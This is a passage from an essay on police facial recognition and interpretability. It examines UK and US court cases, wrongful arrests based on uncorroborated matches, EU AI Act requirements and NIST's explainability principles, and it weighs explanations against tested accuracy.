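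The ICO found similar weaknesses when it audited five forces. Their retrospective searches complied less well with data protection law than their live cameras did (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). Essex Police paused its live cameras because of risks to accuracy and fairness (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). On 4 November 2026 the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

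### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, sued after South Wales Police used cameras in 2017 and 2018 to compare passers-by with a watch list. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) stresses that the court found a legal framework for live face recognition, but says the force had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality laws in two pilots. The judges were more critical of the framework than this suggests, holding that it left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras.

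The equality ruling bears most directly on interpretability. The force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes for one race or sex than for another. Anil Jain, who co-wrote the survey by Jain and colleagues, gave expert evidence for Bridges. He could not say whether the software was biased because its developer, NEC, treated the choice of training photographs as a trade secret. The judges thought the secrecy understandable, but ruled that the force still had its own duty to find out.

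The obstacle in this case was the vendor's secrecy, and a developer could just as easily keep a hand-engineered feature set secret, such as a list of landmark distances. Learned features made the secrecy matter more, because a network's errors depend partly on its training photographs, whereas the LBP formula is not learned from photographs. But the force could have met its duty without seeing NEC's data. In 2023 the NPL tested NEC's software for the police, using volunteers. It found no statistically significant difference between racial groups at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, and more false alerts for Black people at lower settings.

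### Requests for the details of a search

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Francisco Arteaga with robbing a phone shop in 2019. A state unit had found no match for the surveillance footage. Detectives then sent it to the New York Police Department (NYPD), where an analyst returned Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses later picked his photograph from line-ups. His lawyers asked for the software's name, source code and error rates, the full list of candidates with their scores, every edited copy of the still, and details of the analyst's training. They also asked for a list of the measurements, or "nodal points", used to make the template, with the weight of each.

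In June 2023, in State v. Arteaga, an appeals court overturned the trial judge's refusal and ordered disclosure of material about the face recognition search. It reasoned that the defence needed the material to test how reliable the search was and to challenge the witnesses' identifications.

The request for nodal points would have suited Kanade's 1973 system. If the NYPD's software computed embeddings, as most leading products did by 2019, no list of nodal points existed, and even a cooperative vendor could not have produced one. In that case, the loss of interpretability deprived the defendant of information that an older system might have supplied. Most of the other requested items do not depend on the kind of feature the software uses. A candidate list shows whether the software found one outstanding match or twenty faces with nearly the same score, and the edited copies show what images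 the software was given to compare.

Clare Garvie of Georgetown University reported in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) that analysts in the New York Police Department's face recognition unit had pasted other people's open eyes and closed mouths into suspects' pictures before searching. When a blurred picture of a beer thief returned nothing useful, they searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because someone thought the thief looked like him. Even a faithful explanation of the resulting score could not have corrected a search that used an altered picture or a picture of someone else.

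A Florida court had turned down a smaller request in 2018. Police in Jacksonville had photographed a man selling drugs, and a face search led them to Willie Allen Lynch, who maintained that they had the wrong man. Lynch asked for the other faces that the software had returned. The analyst, who did not know how many stars were possible, had testified that the software gave Lynch's picture one star. The appeals court ruled against Lynch because he had not shown that the other pictures would have changed the verdict, though he had little way to show this without having them.

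### Arrests that rested on a match

The disputes in Kentucky, Nevada and Florida that came to a head in 2026 concern what officers did after the search. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. It returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile, according to Uniting Now's *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026). The newsletter relies on Osorio's lawsuit, which says the two men have little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair. Police arrested and jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

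On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled that the constitution forbids arrests that rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which often shields US officials from such suits. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the complaint is true, so the ruling decides the legal question but not the facts. According to the lawsuit, the police department's own policy was to treat matches only as leads.

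A still from a bank camera is hard to match to an old booking photograph. Jain and colleagues note that the accuracy of even the best software begins to decline when two pictures of a person were taken 10 to 12 years apart. Aging and blur lower the right person's score, if that person is in the gallery at all, and a lookalike can then rank first. But the detective had two candidates and could look at both faces. If the lawsuit describes them accurately, comparing them by eye would have raised doubts without a heatmap.

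Jason Killinger alleges in a lawsuit that the facial recognition system of the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a "100%" match between him and a man the casino had banned, and that an officer arrested him although his identity documents showed another name. According to Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, the Innocence Project and the American Civil Liberties Union have taken up the case. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles away in Fort Myers, after a search that local television reported had given a "93%" match. Prosecutors also dropped that case.

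Percentages like these are similarity scores on a scale the vendor chose, but they look like the probability that the two pictures show the same person. In a search through 20 million people, about 20 strangers will reach a score that only one stranger in a million reaches. If the culprit is in the gallery and reaches it too, each of the 21 candidates has roughly a 5% chance of being the culprit before anyone looks at other evidence. Scores can mislead an officer in this way whether the features are learned or hand-engineered. Of the faults in these two cases, clearer output from the software could most easily have prevented this one.

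The pattern extends beyond a few detectives. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the Jacksonville arrests to police treating candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of leads to investigate. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post finding that officers routinely arrested the most likely match without investigating first, regardless of their department's rules. Guariglia was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for a ban on police use.

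Investigators can also mistake a second opinion on a face match for independent evidence. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face recognition search on a dim surveillance still. The New York Times reported that Williams's old driving licence photograph had ranked only ninth among the candidates. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams from a photo line-up. Software selects candidates because they resemble the picture, so a witness who also sees a resemblance adds little. Evidence unrelated to faces, such as a phone's location or a bank record, is much stronger.

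### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk. Software that only confirms a claimed identity, for example at a passport gate, is excluded from that category. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document the design and the tests, build in automatic logging, and state the system's accuracy, including for the groups of people it is meant to be used on. They must also make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output.

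Several duties closely match the failures in the American cases. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They may not rely on the software's output alone to make a decision that harms someone legally. People affected by certain decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role.

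The Act does not specify how detailed such an explanation must be. A threshold, an error rate for similar pictures and a candidate list can help a user interpret a score, but none of them traces the score to parts of the face. A strict court might demand more. No court will test the high-risk duties soon, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them for systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act's ban on most live face recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025.

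### Explanations or tested accuracy

NIST, which measures error rates, has also proposed a standard for explanations. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics and Facial Forensic Algorithms* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) adapted it to face recognition. The last column of the table shows how each principle applies to a match between two embeddings.

| Principle | What the system should do | For a face match |
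|---|---|---|
| Explanation | give evidence or reasons for every output | a bare score or a list of names fails |
| Meaningful | give reasons that the recipient understands | a juror and an engineer need different ones |
| Explanation accuracy | describe correctly how it reached the output | GPT-4o's reasons for another network's verdict fail |
| Knowledge limits | answer only under the conditions it was built for, or when confident enough | it should decline to rank candidates for a badly blurred still |

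Most research on explaining matches concentrates on the first three principles. Following the fourth would have done more for the people who went to jail, because software that returned nothing for a poor picture would not have given the detective a name. A developer can follow it by adding a quality check and a strict threshold, and can set both by testing even if nobody can interpret the template.

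Many scientists therefore put tested accuracy first. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued in a 2016 report on forensic science that only studies of how often a method errs can establish that it is valid, and that an examiner's experience and judgement cannot replace them. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The public also seems to prioritise accuracy. In the research quoted by the ICO, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, 35% officer training and 33% safeguards against bias.

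In *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023), Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin argue that the law should favour systems whose workings people can follow, and that courts are wrong to assume black-box systems are more accurate. RRFNet gives them some support because it divides its score among patches of the face with little loss of accuracy. However, the numbers describing each patch still do not correspond to named features.

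A stronger reason to want explanations is that an error rate holds only for pictures like those in the test. LightCNN-29 got nearly all the body-camera frames right in office light but most of them wrong in daylight. Jain and colleagues want explanations to show whether the features a system relies on will keep it accurate over time and under different conditions. An engineer who knew that a network relied on hairlines could predict errors on people wearing hats before any test. Heatmaps can give such hints about a network in general, even if they help little with a single match.

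A more direct test is available for an individual defendant. An expert could take photographs of thousands of known people, degrade them until they are as dark and blurred as the exhibit, run them through the same software against the same gallery, and count how often a stranger scores as high as the defendant did. The expert would need access to the software, which a court can order, but would not need to understand the numbers in the template. A jury could learn from the result how reliable such matches are on average, but not whether this match was an error. In Osorio's case, establishing the error took proof that he had not been at the bank.
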